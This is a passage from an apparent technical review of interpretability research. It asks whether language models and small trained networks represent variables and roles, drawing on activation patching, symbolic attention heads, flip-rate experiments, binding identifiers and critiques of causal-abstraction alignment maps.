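3. **Test the network without external memory.** It should give its answer in one token, immediately after the question, because even a two-token answer lets it read something it has written.
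4. **Add the text, then interfere with it.** Researchers can change an intermediate state and let the model continue. If the text is serving as memory, the answer should be the one that follows from the changed state.
5. **Add the interpreter, then interfere with that.** Researchers can make it return a different result and see whether the answer changes. They can also ask the network to carry out the same program in writing.

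A further control is to replace the reasoning with meaningless filler tokens, one of four tests in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026). If the score stays high, the model didn't need the content of the reasoning. It may still have used the extra positions, because a network can store intermediate results in its internal values there, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

| Result | Best-supported reading |
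|---|---|
| Correct in one token, even on long problems | The network has a procedure or a shortcut of its own |
| Correct only with text, and follows changed values | The network and its text carry out the procedure together |
| Correct with text, but ignores changed values | The answer may not depend on that part of the text |
| Correct only with the interpreter | The interpreter carries out the procedure, and the network supplies the program |

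The third result is harder to interpret with capable models, because they may notice the planted error and return to the question to correct it. Researchers with access to a model's internals can block attention from the answer to the question, as *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) does, so that information has to pass through the written reasoning. Without that access, they can start a new conversation that contains the rules, the changed state and the number of moves left, but not the starting state. The model then can't tell that the state was changed, so a wrong answer can't come from correcting it.

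## Looking for variables inside a language model

When a model answers without writing out its steps, researchers with access to its internal values can change those values instead, much as they would change a number in a written step.

Test scores alone can't show whether a network has variables, because a transformer can also handle unfamiliar symbols by the kind of matching that Boix-Adserà and colleagues analysed. To test for variable binding, researchers need to find the placeholders and their values inside the network and check that the network's answer depends on them.

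### Patching one prompt with values from another

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for variables in Meta's Llama-3.1 70B. Their task used the same kind of patterns that Marcus played to infants. Each prompt gave two complete examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and a third example without its last token. For instance, after "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", the model should complete "ks ixe" with "ks".

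The model got 95% of these problems right. Repeating one of the last two tokens at random would have scored about 50%. The researchers drew the tokens at random and never used the same token in two examples, so statistics about which tokens usually occur together wouldn't have helped.

To find out how the model did this, they used activation patching between the original prompt and two others:

| Prompt | First example | Second example | Incomplete example | Right answer |
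|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ABA) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Changed rule (ABB) | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| Swapped tokens (ABA) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

In both the original and the changed-rule prompt, the first example ends in "iac" and the right answer is "ks". But the final "iac" has role A in the original, where it matches the first token, and role B in the other prompt, where it matches the second. Patching with this pair takes three runs:

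1. Run the model on the changed-rule prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the original prompt and record how strongly it prefers "ks" to "ixe".
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but overwrite the values at one place, such as one attention head's output at the last token of each complete example, with the saved ones. The rest of the network then continues as usual.

If the copied values represent only the token "iac", they are the same in both prompts, so the patch should change nothing. If they represent its role, the model should treat the examples as ABB and complete "ks ixe" with "ixe". That answer is wrong for both prompts, so the patch can't produce it just by carrying over the other prompt's answer.

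The swapped-token prompt uses the same rule but has a different answer. Copying values that represent the answer should therefore change the output from "ks" to "ixe", while copying values that represent only "role A" should have no effect.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each patch with a causal mediation score:

s = [f(c\*, y\*) − f(c\*, y)] − [f(c, y\*) − f(c, y)]

Here c is the original prompt and c\* is the same prompt with the patch. The original answer is y ("ks"), and y\* is the answer the patch should produce ("ixe"). The function f gives a token's logit, the number the model computes for each possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. The score s is how much the patch raises the logit of "ixe" relative to that of "ks". If the logit of "ks" is 3 higher than that of "ixe" without the patch and 1 higher with it, s = −1 − (−3) = 2.

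As that example shows, the score can be positive even if the model's answer stays the same. A score of s multiplies the odds of "ixe" against "ks" by eˢ. The highest scores for single heads at the ends of the examples were only about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65, so no one head determines the rule. Yang and colleagues averaged the scores over 200 prompts. They counted a head only if its score passed a threshold, set so that the chance of any of the model's 5,120 heads passing by luck was below 5%.

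The choice of prompts matters because a patch can carry more information than the researchers intend. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes an attention head in a Qwen model that seemed to represent the operation in questions about clock times. Switching the head off harmed performance, restoring its values repaired most of the damage, and information about the task could be decoded from those values. When Quirke copied the head's values from an addition question into a subtraction question, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. However, copying values from another subtraction question raised the log-probability of that same answer by 1.338. Without this second comparison, the head would have seemed to carry the addition operation, when it was carrying general information about the prompt.

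### Three kinds of attention head

Yang and colleagues propose that Llama completes the pattern in three stages, each with its own attention heads:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, work out a token's role. At the second "iac" in "iac ilege iac", the head finds that the token matches the first one. It then passes on the matching token's position in the example rather than its identity, and the result stands for A.
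2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, predict the next role. At the end of the prompt, they look back at the last token of each complete example, find A both times and predict A again.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, turn the predicted role back into a token. They find the token with role A in the incomplete example, "ks", and copy it.

The patches had effects where this account predicts. With the changed-rule prompt, they had effects in early layers at the last token of each complete example and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. With the swapped-token prompt, they had effects in later layers at the end of the prompt.

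The heads also attended to the expected tokens. The symbol abstraction heads attended from the third token to the first in ABA examples, and from the third to the second in ABB examples. At the end of the prompt, the retrieval heads attended to the first token of the incomplete example under ABA and to the second under ABB.

To find out what the heads' outputs represented, Yang and colleagues built four prompts from each of 40 sets of tokens, varying the roles and the tokens separately. They then measured how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of prompts. Outputs that represent roles should be similar when the role is the same, and outputs that represent tokens should be similar when the token is the same. The table shows how closely the observed similarities correlated with each prediction:

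| Heads | Prediction from roles | Prediction from tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

This fits the proposed order, from tokens to roles and back. When the model got a problem wrong, the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads followed the roles less closely, as they should if the model relies on them. The keys of the symbol abstraction heads fit the proposal less well. They should identify tokens so that the head can find a match, but they correlated more with the prediction from roles (0.62) than with the prediction from tokens (0.22).

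Finally, Yang and colleagues switched off the heads of each kind, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off almost all the heads in the model to get the same effect.

These experiments explain little about how the model links "ks" to A. Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds information about the role to the internal values at the token's position. Earlier researchers found that language models link people or objects to their attributes this way, but Yang and colleagues didn't isolate the link in the ABA/ABB task. Variable binding needs such a link, so the evidence is stronger for representations of roles than for the whole binding process.

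The symbolic induction heads seem to be different from the model's ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. How strongly a head behaved like an ordinary induction head had almost no correlation (0.11) with its score as a symbolic induction head. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the model relies on ordinary induction, which requires no roles.

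### The same heads in other models

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching in 12 other models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were almost perfect after ten examples and had all three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads, but they had heads that passed the patching tests for the other two kinds. A head can therefore pass the test for a symbolic induction head even when there is little sign of the earlier stage that should supply its input.

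Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, independently found the three stages in smaller models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Gemma 2-2B completed only 17% of ABA patterns after one example, but was almost perfect after ten. Most of the important heads were the same with one example as with ten, and their effects grew up to eightfold as Wessel added examples. When Wessel copied these heads' outputs from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts, accuracy rose from 17% to 88%. The model therefore had much of the circuit for the task even when it usually failed, which is another reason not to infer from a low score that a network has no rule.

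Other networks may do the task differently. Small networks that Li and Webb trained from scratch on the same task developed symbol abstraction heads but completed the pattern without the other two kinds of head.

### Do the roles depend on the tokens?

If a head represents role A, its output should be the same whichever token has that role. In the similarity analysis, the symbol abstraction heads' outputs also reflected the tokens, which suggests that this is only partly true. In an earlier version of their paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model probably carries out the three stages approximately.

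An output can still contain a part that represents the role in the same way for every token. To look for such a part, Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the rule from the heads' outputs, then tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. The classifier was right 98.6% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads. This is good evidence that the outputs contain information about the rule, but not that the model uses it.

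Wessel tested this by patching between prompts that had no tokens in common. The target prompt had one example, and the symbolic induction heads' outputs came from a prompt with ten. These are the percentages of ABA patterns that each model completed correctly:

| Model | No patch | Patch from shared tokens | Patch from different tokens | Patch to random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 9.0 |
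| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 30.0 |

In Llama, the patch worked just as well with different tokens. In Gemma it kept 69% of its effect, and in Qwen 52%. The heads in all three models therefore carry usable information that doesn't depend on the tokens, but in Gemma and Qwen they also carry some token-specific information.

Another of Wessel's experiments comes closer to testing variable binding. She averaged the outputs of 29 important heads in Gemma over many ABA prompts, which removes most of what is specific to any one prompt. She then added the average to the model's residual stream in prompts that contained two tokens and no examples. The model repeated the first token 86% of the time, up from 1%. A similar average from ABB prompts made it repeat the second token 88.5% of the time. The same signal produced different tokens in different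 prompts, as we'd expect if it refers to a placeholder and the model looks up the placeholder's value. When Wessel also switched off the retrieval heads, the model repeated the first token only 13% of the time.

But Wessel had multiplied the averages by 25 to get these results. Without this scaling, the ABA average raised accuracy only to 2%. The experiment therefore shows that Gemma can look up a token in this way, but it is weaker evidence that Gemma normally does.

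The placeholders may also be simpler than general variables, because they may only mark positions. In this task, A is always the first token of an example and B is always the second, so "predict A" means the same as "copy the first token". Yang and colleagues used four-token patterns, such as AABA and ABCB, to separate roles from positions in one part of the mechanism. The queries and keys that determine where symbolic induction heads attend followed a token's position in its example more closely than the role of the token before it. "The first token" is still a placeholder in Marcus's sense, because any token can come first. But the evidence is compatible with a mechanism that copies from one of two positions, which requires much less than a general ability to create variables.

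### Following variables through a program

The transformer that Wu and colleagues trained to read short programs had to follow one variable to another. A shortened program might contain the lines b = 8, d = 3, q = b, e = d and z = q, then ask for z. The answer takes three steps, from z to q, from q to b and from b to 8, while d and e are distractions. The real programs had 16 assignments and needed between one and four steps. The model had 12 layers and trained on 450,000 programs and nothing else, so the researchers could follow how its method developed:

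| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Guessed a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | About 56% | Relied on numbers in the first two lines |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Over 99.9% by the end | Followed the assignments |

The middle row shows how high a model can score without following the assignments. In the generated programs, long chains tended to start near the top, so the number in the first line was often the answer. At this stage the model did better on longer chains than on shorter ones, the opposite of what we would expect if it were working through them step by step.

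To trace how the finished model found the answer, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain, for example from b = 8 to b = 3. They saved the residual stream from the model's run on the changed program and copied it into the run on the original, one position and layer at a time. If the model then answered 3, the value had been at that position and layer, and the model was using it. In many programs, the number moved along the chain through successive layers. In the example above, it would appear at the "b" in q = b, then at the "q" in z = q, and finally in the last line.

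One attention head moved the number in both the second and third steps, so the model seems to reuse an operation for different steps and variables. Variable names and numbers seem to occupy separate parts of the residual stream. Swapping only the number part changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time. The researchers found these parts with trained classifiers, and such searches need separate checks. The model did about as well when they left 10% of the variable-number combinations out of its training, so it wasn't relying on memorized assignments. They didn't test it on unfamiliar letters.

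The model doesn't appear to keep a complete table of variables in one place. Wu and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read every variable's value from the residual stream at the end of each line, and the best one got the whole table right only 8.9% of the time. They suggest that the model tracks only the variables relevant to the question, but it can't do this on the earlier lines, because the question comes last and information in this model flows only forwards. When the model processes q = b, it has no information yet about whether the question will be about z or e. It more likely stores each variable's information at that variable's own line and looks it up when it reaches the question, which would fit Wu and colleagues' description of the residual stream as addressable memory.

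In programs that needed four steps, Wu and colleagues could trace the number only partway through the chain. Yet the model remained accurate on chains of up to 13 steps, as long as the answer wasn't near the top of the program. The steps they traced took place in only a few of the model's 12 layers, too few to carry out 13 steps one after another. The model might combine steps, for example by reusing at one line a link it has already worked out at another, but the experiments didn't test this.

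The final model also kept its early shortcut. When the answer was in the first line, the first layers usually moved the number straight to the end of the program instead of passing it along the chain. This worked for programs of about the training length, but accuracy fell sharply for those with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. When the answer was further down, accuracy stayed high for programs of up to 25 lines. The model therefore used two methods to score over 99.9%, and someone who knew both could predict which longer programs it would get wrong.

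### From patterns to other kinds of reasoning

Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning in large language models depends on symbolic mechanisms of this kind and not just on statistical approximation. The ABA/ABB task is a narrow basis for such a broad conclusion because, as Wessel points out, the task is essentially a table with three columns and a copying operation.

Yang and colleagues therefore also tested Llama-3.1 70B on letter-string analogies, using only the successor and predecessor transformations, and on verbal analogies that required a synonym or an antonym. They found the same three kinds of head, in the same order through the layers.

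However, the individual heads often differed. Symbolic induction heads with high scores for synonyms tended to have low scores for antonyms, with a correlation of −0.63. The correlation was 0.57 for successors and predecessors, and 0.54 for ABA and ABB. These results suggest that the model has several specialised mechanisms with a similar layout, because if it had one general mechanism for applying any rule, the same heads should matter for every relation.

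Unlike copying, the analogies can't be solved by a rule that ignores the identity of the words, because a word's antonym depends on its meaning. In the letter-string problems, the model seems to retrieve a letter first and then change it in the MLPs of later layers. Patching shows where this change happens, but not whether the MLPs apply a rule about alphabetical order or look up one of 26 stored pairs.

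It's also harder to assign fixed roles to heads on less artificial tasks. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave every attention head in four Llama models an adjustable gate and searched ten times for settings that preserved performance. They found several sets of heads, with little overlap, that could each do the same task. On grammar and commonsense questions, in most of the models, fewer than 5% of the heads helped in all ten searches. On mathematics, the figure was between 18% and 38%. An accurate diagram of one set of heads can therefore leave out other ways the model could reach the same answer.

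Tracking a change is harder than looking up a fixed value, because the model has to replace an old link with a new one. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) identifies heads that keep track of which object is in which box after two objects swap places. The experiments cover only one swap, and it isn't known whether the same heads could keep track after several swaps, or when objects are added or removed.

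## Comparing test scores with internal mechanisms in networks trained from scratch

Li and Webb trained their own networks on the ABA/ABB task, so they could vary the training data and compare each network's test score with its internal mechanisms. Researchers who study a finished model such as Llama can't change its training data, so they can describe its attention heads but can't easily find out why it developed them.

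Each prompt contains one complete example and the first two tokens of another. In "k m k p r", the example follows the pattern ABA, so the next token should be p. In "k m m p r", the pattern is ABB, so the next token should be r. The researchers drew the tokens at random from a made-up vocabulary. Most of their networks used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and roughly 90 million weights.

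These transformers developed symbol abstraction heads like those that Yang and colleagues found in Llama, but applied the rule differently. Li and Webb trained classifiers to pick the right answer on prompts with one rule, then tested them on the other rule. In the first five layers, the classifiers always chose the token with the same role as before, which was now wrong, while in the last five they always chose the right answer. The network seems to store p and r by role first, then rearrange them according to the rule.

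### The flip rate

To test whether a network uses a representation of the role, Li and Webb changed it and watched the answer:

1. Run the network on 1,000 ABA prompts and average its internal values at the third token, layer by layer.
2. Do the same with 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. What belongs to particular tokens should be equal in both averages, so the difference between them should reflect only the rule.
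3. Take a new ABA prompt and, at the third token in every layer, replace the internal values z with z − e(ABA) + e(ABB), where e stands for the averages. For ABB prompts, exchange the two averages.
4. Check whether the network now gives the answer that the other rule requires.

For "k m k p r", the answer should change from p to r even though the text is the same. The flip rate is the proportion of 400 test prompts on which the network gives the other rule's answer. If the change only destroyed the information about the rule, and the network then chose at random between the two answers, the flip rate would be about 50%. A rate near 100% is good evidence of a signal that works the same way for different tokens.

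The signal may be simpler than a general variable. With only two rules, the third token has role A exactly when the rule is ABA, so the flip rate can't show whether the signal encodes the token's role or only which of the two rules applies.

### Four changes to the training data

Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways. For most of these comparisons, they measured the flip rate when a network first reached 95% accuracy.

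| What they varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Vocabulary size | 100 tokens | 5% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The test score and the flip rate agreed when the networks had very few training prompts. These networks learned their training prompts but failed on new ones, and they had no usable role signal.

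In the vocabulary experiment, 100 tokens and two rules allow about 188 million possible prompts, and the networks trained on two million of them. Nearly every test prompt was therefore new, yet the networks got at least 95% right with a flip rate of only 5%. An ordinary test would not have distinguished them from the networks trained with a 500-token vocabulary.

A network can succeed without comparing tokens by storing the rule for each example separately. A vocabulary of 100 tokens allows only 19,800 three-token examples, so each appears about 100 times in training. With 500 tokens, each appears about four times, and with 10,000, most never appear. This would explain why the flip rate rises sharply between 100 and 500 tokens, but Li and Webb didn't test it. They attribute the early solution to "first-order statistics", meaning facts about single tokens. That can't be the whole explanation,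 because single tokens carry no information about the rule in these data, so the network must also use combinations of tokens.

The comparison between two rules and ten has a confound. The two rules are three tokens long, while the ten are five tokens long and some, such as ABCBA, have a third role. The longer patterns, and not just the number of rules, may have affected the results.

### What reversing the roles revealed

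When half the vocabulary appears only as A in the training data and the other half only as B, a network can identify the rule from the third token alone. Networks trained on such data still scored close to 100% on ordinary test prompts.

Li and Webb then swapped the two groups of tokens, as in the reversal test on T5. Networks trained on fully biased data with 100 tokens failed, while those trained on unbiased data passed. With a larger vocabulary, networks passed however biased the training data were. This fits the earlier finding that networks rely on whichever cue is easier to learn, since learning which group each token belongs to is harder when there are thousands of tokens.

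A network could pass the reversal test without comparing the tokens in the example, by choosing whichever of the last two tokens belongs to the same group as the third. Suppose k and p appear only as A in training, and m and r only as B. The reversed prompt "m k m r p" should continue with r, which this method would choose because r is in the same group as m. Prompts whose tokens all come from one group would test for this, because the method couldn't distinguish between the last two tokens.

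The flip rates for biased data are also harder to interpret than those for small vocabularies. Li and Webb calculated the averages from ordinary prompts but measured the flips on reversed ones. A rate near zero could mean that the network has no role signal, or that its signal works differently on reversed prompts. They don't state the vocabulary size they used to get the 98% for unbiased data, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the 5% from the vocabulary experiment.

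### A role signal that arrives late

The networks with small vocabularies eventually developed the role signal. When Li and Webb kept training them long after accuracy had levelled off, the flip rate rose sharply. With a 50-token vocabulary, this took about 6.5 times as many training steps as reaching 95% accuracy.

The network that Wu and colleagues trained to follow variables through programs jumped in accuracy when it changed method, so the change was easy to notice. Here the score was already high before the change, so a researcher who tested only behaviour would have missed it. A researcher who measured the flip rate only early in training would have concluded that these networks don't develop a role signal.

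A much smaller network, with two layers and about half a million weights, had a flip rate of 96% by the time it reached 95% accuracy on the 50-token task. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. But 50 tokens allow only 4,900 different examples, which half a million weights could probably store. The statistical solution may instead have been harder for the small network to learn. The small network did take longer than the large one to reach 95% accuracy. Li and Webb say it's unclear how these phases would unfold in large models, which train on mixed data in several stages.

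### Variety can help or hinder

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that varied training data matters. In its task, a "trigger" token appears twice, and the network must repeat the token that followed it the first time. During training, the same number of irrelevant tokens, ℓ, comes before each trigger. For ℓ = 3, the triggers are at positions 4 and 9 and the answer is at position 5. A network can find the answer by looking for the earlier trigger, or by calculating (9 + 1)/2 = 5 from the second trigger's position. Both methods get every training example right, but only the first works when the number of irrelevant tokens before each trigger differs.

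For a simplified one-layer transformer, Kawata and colleagues prove that the method it learns depends on

R = max(q(ℓ)/ℓ) / Σ(q(ℓ)/ℓ)

where q(ℓ) is the probability of gap length ℓ in training. If every gap has the same length, R is 1. If lengths from 10 to 19 are equally likely, R is about 0.14. Below a certain threshold, the network learns to look for the trigger. Above a second threshold of similar size, it learns the positional shortcut.

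Both thresholds shrink in proportion to the number of different triggers. A larger set of triggers therefore makes the general method harder to learn unless the gaps also become more varied. More diverse data helps only if the variety makes the shortcut less useful without weakening the signal for the rule. The proof covers only one large training step for each of two sets of weights, and the network receives the identity of the previous token as part of its input.

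### Networks without attention

Li and Webb also changed the architecture, using 10,000 tokens throughout:

| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate MLP weights for each position | 100% |
| Queries, keys and values all computed with the same weights | 100% |
| A small MLP scores how well tokens match | about 90% |
| Plain MLP with no attention | 100% |

They conclude that data diversity matters more than architecture. The plain MLP reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about 40,000 training steps to reach its highest accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. But some of the architectural changes were limited. For example, the transformer with separate MLP weights still used the same attention weights at every position.

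The flip rate also means something slightly different for the plain MLP, because this network mixes all positions together and the researchers had to add the difference between the averages to its whole internal state. The result shows that the MLP has a signal for the rule that works across tokens, but not that it attaches a role to the third token. Li and Webb acknowledge that they don't know how the MLP does the task.

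### Does this contradict the proof about MLPs?

Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that MLPs fail on template tasks, such as ABA/ABB, when the test symbols never occur in training. The theorem does not cover Li and Webb's test, which used new combinations of tokens from the training vocabulary. In the architecture experiment, the networks trained on five million prompts built from 10,000 tokens, so each token appeared about 500 times in each of the four roles (A and B in the example, A and B in the query).

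The proof also assumes one-hot inputs, so two unseen letters can be swapped in one position only, which turns YY into YZ. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) points out that this argument fails if a shared table first converts tokens into embeddings, as in Li and Webb's MLP. Swapping Y and Z in the table changes both positions, so YY becomes ZZ, which is still a matching pair.

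That paper also trained an MLP with embeddings to judge whether two symbols were the same, training it on half of the symbols and testing it on the other half. The MLP did substantially better than chance with more than about 512 symbols in total, and was almost perfect with more than about 4,096. So an MLP can handle unseen symbols on at least one task to which the original proof seemed to apply.

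Li and Webb's MLP might not be able to do the same. Their task requires a network to produce the right token, while the same-or-different task only requires a yes or no. Producing an unseen token is harder, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that even large transformers can fail to copy an unseen token. A network with a flip rate of 100% might therefore still fail a held-out-symbol test.

### Binding identifiers

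Li and Webb repeated the main experiments on a task that requires linking entities to attributes. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network should answer "tall". The actual prompts used random tokens in new pairings.

The task builds on work by Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. They gave a version of Meta's LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters short texts in which, for instance, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model marks each pair with a binding identifier, a list of numbers that it adds to its internal values for both members of the pair:

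- value at the name = f(name) + b(k)
- value at the country = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is the pair's number, and b(k) and c(k) are the forms the identifier takes for names and countries. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose identifier matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second identifiers by averaging over many texts, and used it to exchange them. The table shows how often the model then gave the answer that matched the original text:

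| Identifiers exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the best evidence for identifiers. Making both exchanges restored the right answers, because each name again matched its own country. If the exchanges had only damaged the model's internal values, two would have done more harm than one. Random changes had almost no effect.

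In their version, Li and Webb exchanged the identifier at the final token, which names the entity in question. The flip rate was 100% for both a transformer and an MLP. It was 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens, which allows at most 800 prompts, few enough for a network to memorize. When every token served only as an entity or only as an attribute, the flip rate was 44%. This figure is hard to interpret because a network that guessed between the two attributes would score about 50%.

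With two pairs, an identifier may mean no more than "first pair" or "second pair". *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that models encode the order of the pairs, and that changing this encoding makes a model give a different attribute for the same entity. But order alone doesn't explain how models handle longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) built prompts in which three ways of finding an answer would give different results after patching. A model might use the position of the pair, look for the pair that contains the word in the question, or follow a pointer directly to the answer. With 20 groups of words, position largely determined one Gemma model's answers for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour in the middle, where the model relied more on the other two methods.

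Training can shift this balance. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to find the label attached to a coloured shape in lists of up to eight shapes. Its accuracy was perfect on lists of that length but averaged 37.2% on longer ones. Patching showed that the model relied almost entirely on position. The researchers then trained it on pictures of the shapes, followed by a mixture of pictures and text, still with no more than eight shapes. The model began to match shapes by their identity, and its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

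Pictures take up many more tokens than short descriptions, so the improvement might have come from practice with longer inputs. Buzeta and colleagues tested this by padding the text-only examples with meaningless tokens. This raised accuracy on longer lists to 57.5%, so longer inputs may explain much of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

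## Checking that the internal evidence is not produced by the search

In many patching experiments, researchers propose a variable, such as the difference between two numbers, and train a second program to search a network's internal values for the part that behaves like it. The training rewards this program whenever swapping that part's values produces the answer their theory predicts. A flexible enough program can produce the predicted answers even in a network that has no such variable.

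### From swaps to causal abstraction

Psychologists have tested children and chimpanzees on a task with two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. One algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables:

1. B₁ is whether the first two objects match.
2. B₂ is whether the last two objects match.
3. The answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are the same.

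An engineer can build a small network that works this way, along the lines of an example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. If the objects are digits x₁ to x₄, the early units compute p = |x₁ − x₂| and q = |x₃ − x₄|, and the later ones compute

y = |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)

For digits, y is positive only when exactly one pair matches, so the network answers "no" if y is positive and "yes" otherwise.

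On the input 5 5 2 2, both differences are zero and the network answers "yes". On 3 8 4 4, p is 5. If we copy this p into the network's run on 5 5 2 2, y becomes 5 − 4.95 = 0.05 and the answer changes to "no". The algorithm's answer also changes to "no" if we replace its B₁ with the value from 3 8 4 4.

This kind of activation patching is called an interchange intervention. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two agree when nobody intervenes and such swaps always have matching effects in both. In practice, researchers report the interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the percentage of test swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

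Trained networks rarely store B₁ in its own units. Suppose one unit held p + q and another held p − q. Copying either unit would carry over information about both pairs. But half their sum is p and half their difference is q, so we could convert the values to p and q, swap p, and convert back. An alignment map is an invertible function that does this conversion for a whole layer. It may be a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles; a more general linear map, which can also stretch; or a non-linear map, such as a reversible neural network.

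Researchers usually find the map with distributed alignment search. They leave the network's weights fixed, try many swaps, and adjust the map to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's. In a network trained on the matching task, Atticus Geiger and colleagues found no groups of units corresponding to B₁ and B₂, but a rotation revealed both.

### With any map allowed, any algorithm fits

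Marcus proposed to settle whether a network manipulates symbols by matching its parts to those of a symbolic system, but he didn't say what counts as a match. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that matching effects are not a strict enough standard if researchers may use any alignment map. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
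- Different inputs always produce different values in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the values leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for swaps of values that actual inputs can produce.

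A network might solve the matching task without ever working out B₁. Each input would still leave its own distinct state in a layer, so a map could give each state its own code number and write that number in every converted position. For example, 5 5 2 2 might become (17, 17) and 3 8 4 4 might become (42, 42). Replacing the first 17 with 42 gives (42, 17), a code that no ordinary input has, so the map can convert it back into any unused state. From this code, whoever builds the map can tell that B₁ should come from 3 8 4 4 and the rest from 5 5 2 2, work out that the algorithm would answer "no", and choose a state that makes the network answer "no".

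A map like this stores the algorithm's answers. The network contributes only the last step, from a state to an answer, so a perfect score is no evidence that it computes B₁.

Philosophers had a similar dispute about physical objects. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if we can match a computation's states to an object's states however we like, almost anything implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations. The theorem shows that this reply must also restrict how we may divide the object into parts.

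### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but a search might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran searches on Pythia, a family of open language models. In their task, a model reads a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then picks the other name.

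With non-linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% in untrained models with random weights, at all four sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. These models couldn't do the task, and the two smallest couldn't do it even after full training.

This result doesn't follow from the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The algorithm also isn't a causal abstraction of an untrained model, because the two give different outputs when nobody intervenes. Interchange-intervention accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it is measured only on runs with a swap.

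The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before the model had been trained. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end, roughly in step with the model's performance.

Sutter and colleagues also trained a small MLP on the matching task. With linear maps, B₁ and B₂ were much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest that the network had finished using them by then. With a non-linear map, the scores were nearly perfect in all three layers. Even in MLPs with random weights, the most complex maps scored over 80%, where guessing would score about 50%.

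An algorithm whose proposed variable was the first object itself was harder to fit, and accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The non-linear map memorised 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but when given 1.28 million it scored no more than 55% even on the swaps it was trained on, because it was too small to hold the lookup table that the proof describes. The maps used in practice are therefore less powerful than the theorem allows, but some are still powerful enough to supply an algorithm that the network lacks.

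### What restricting the map achieves

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps. Testing this requires networks whose algorithm we already know. Sutter and colleagues built some for a task with three pairs of objects, where the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. Two algorithms solve this task. The two-check algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds. The one-check algorithm first finds out whether either outer pair matches, then answers "yes" if one does and the middle pair also matches.

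The researchers trained one network to use each algorithm in its second layer, then searched both networks for both algorithms:

| Algorithm built into the network | Map | Score for two-check | Score for one-check |
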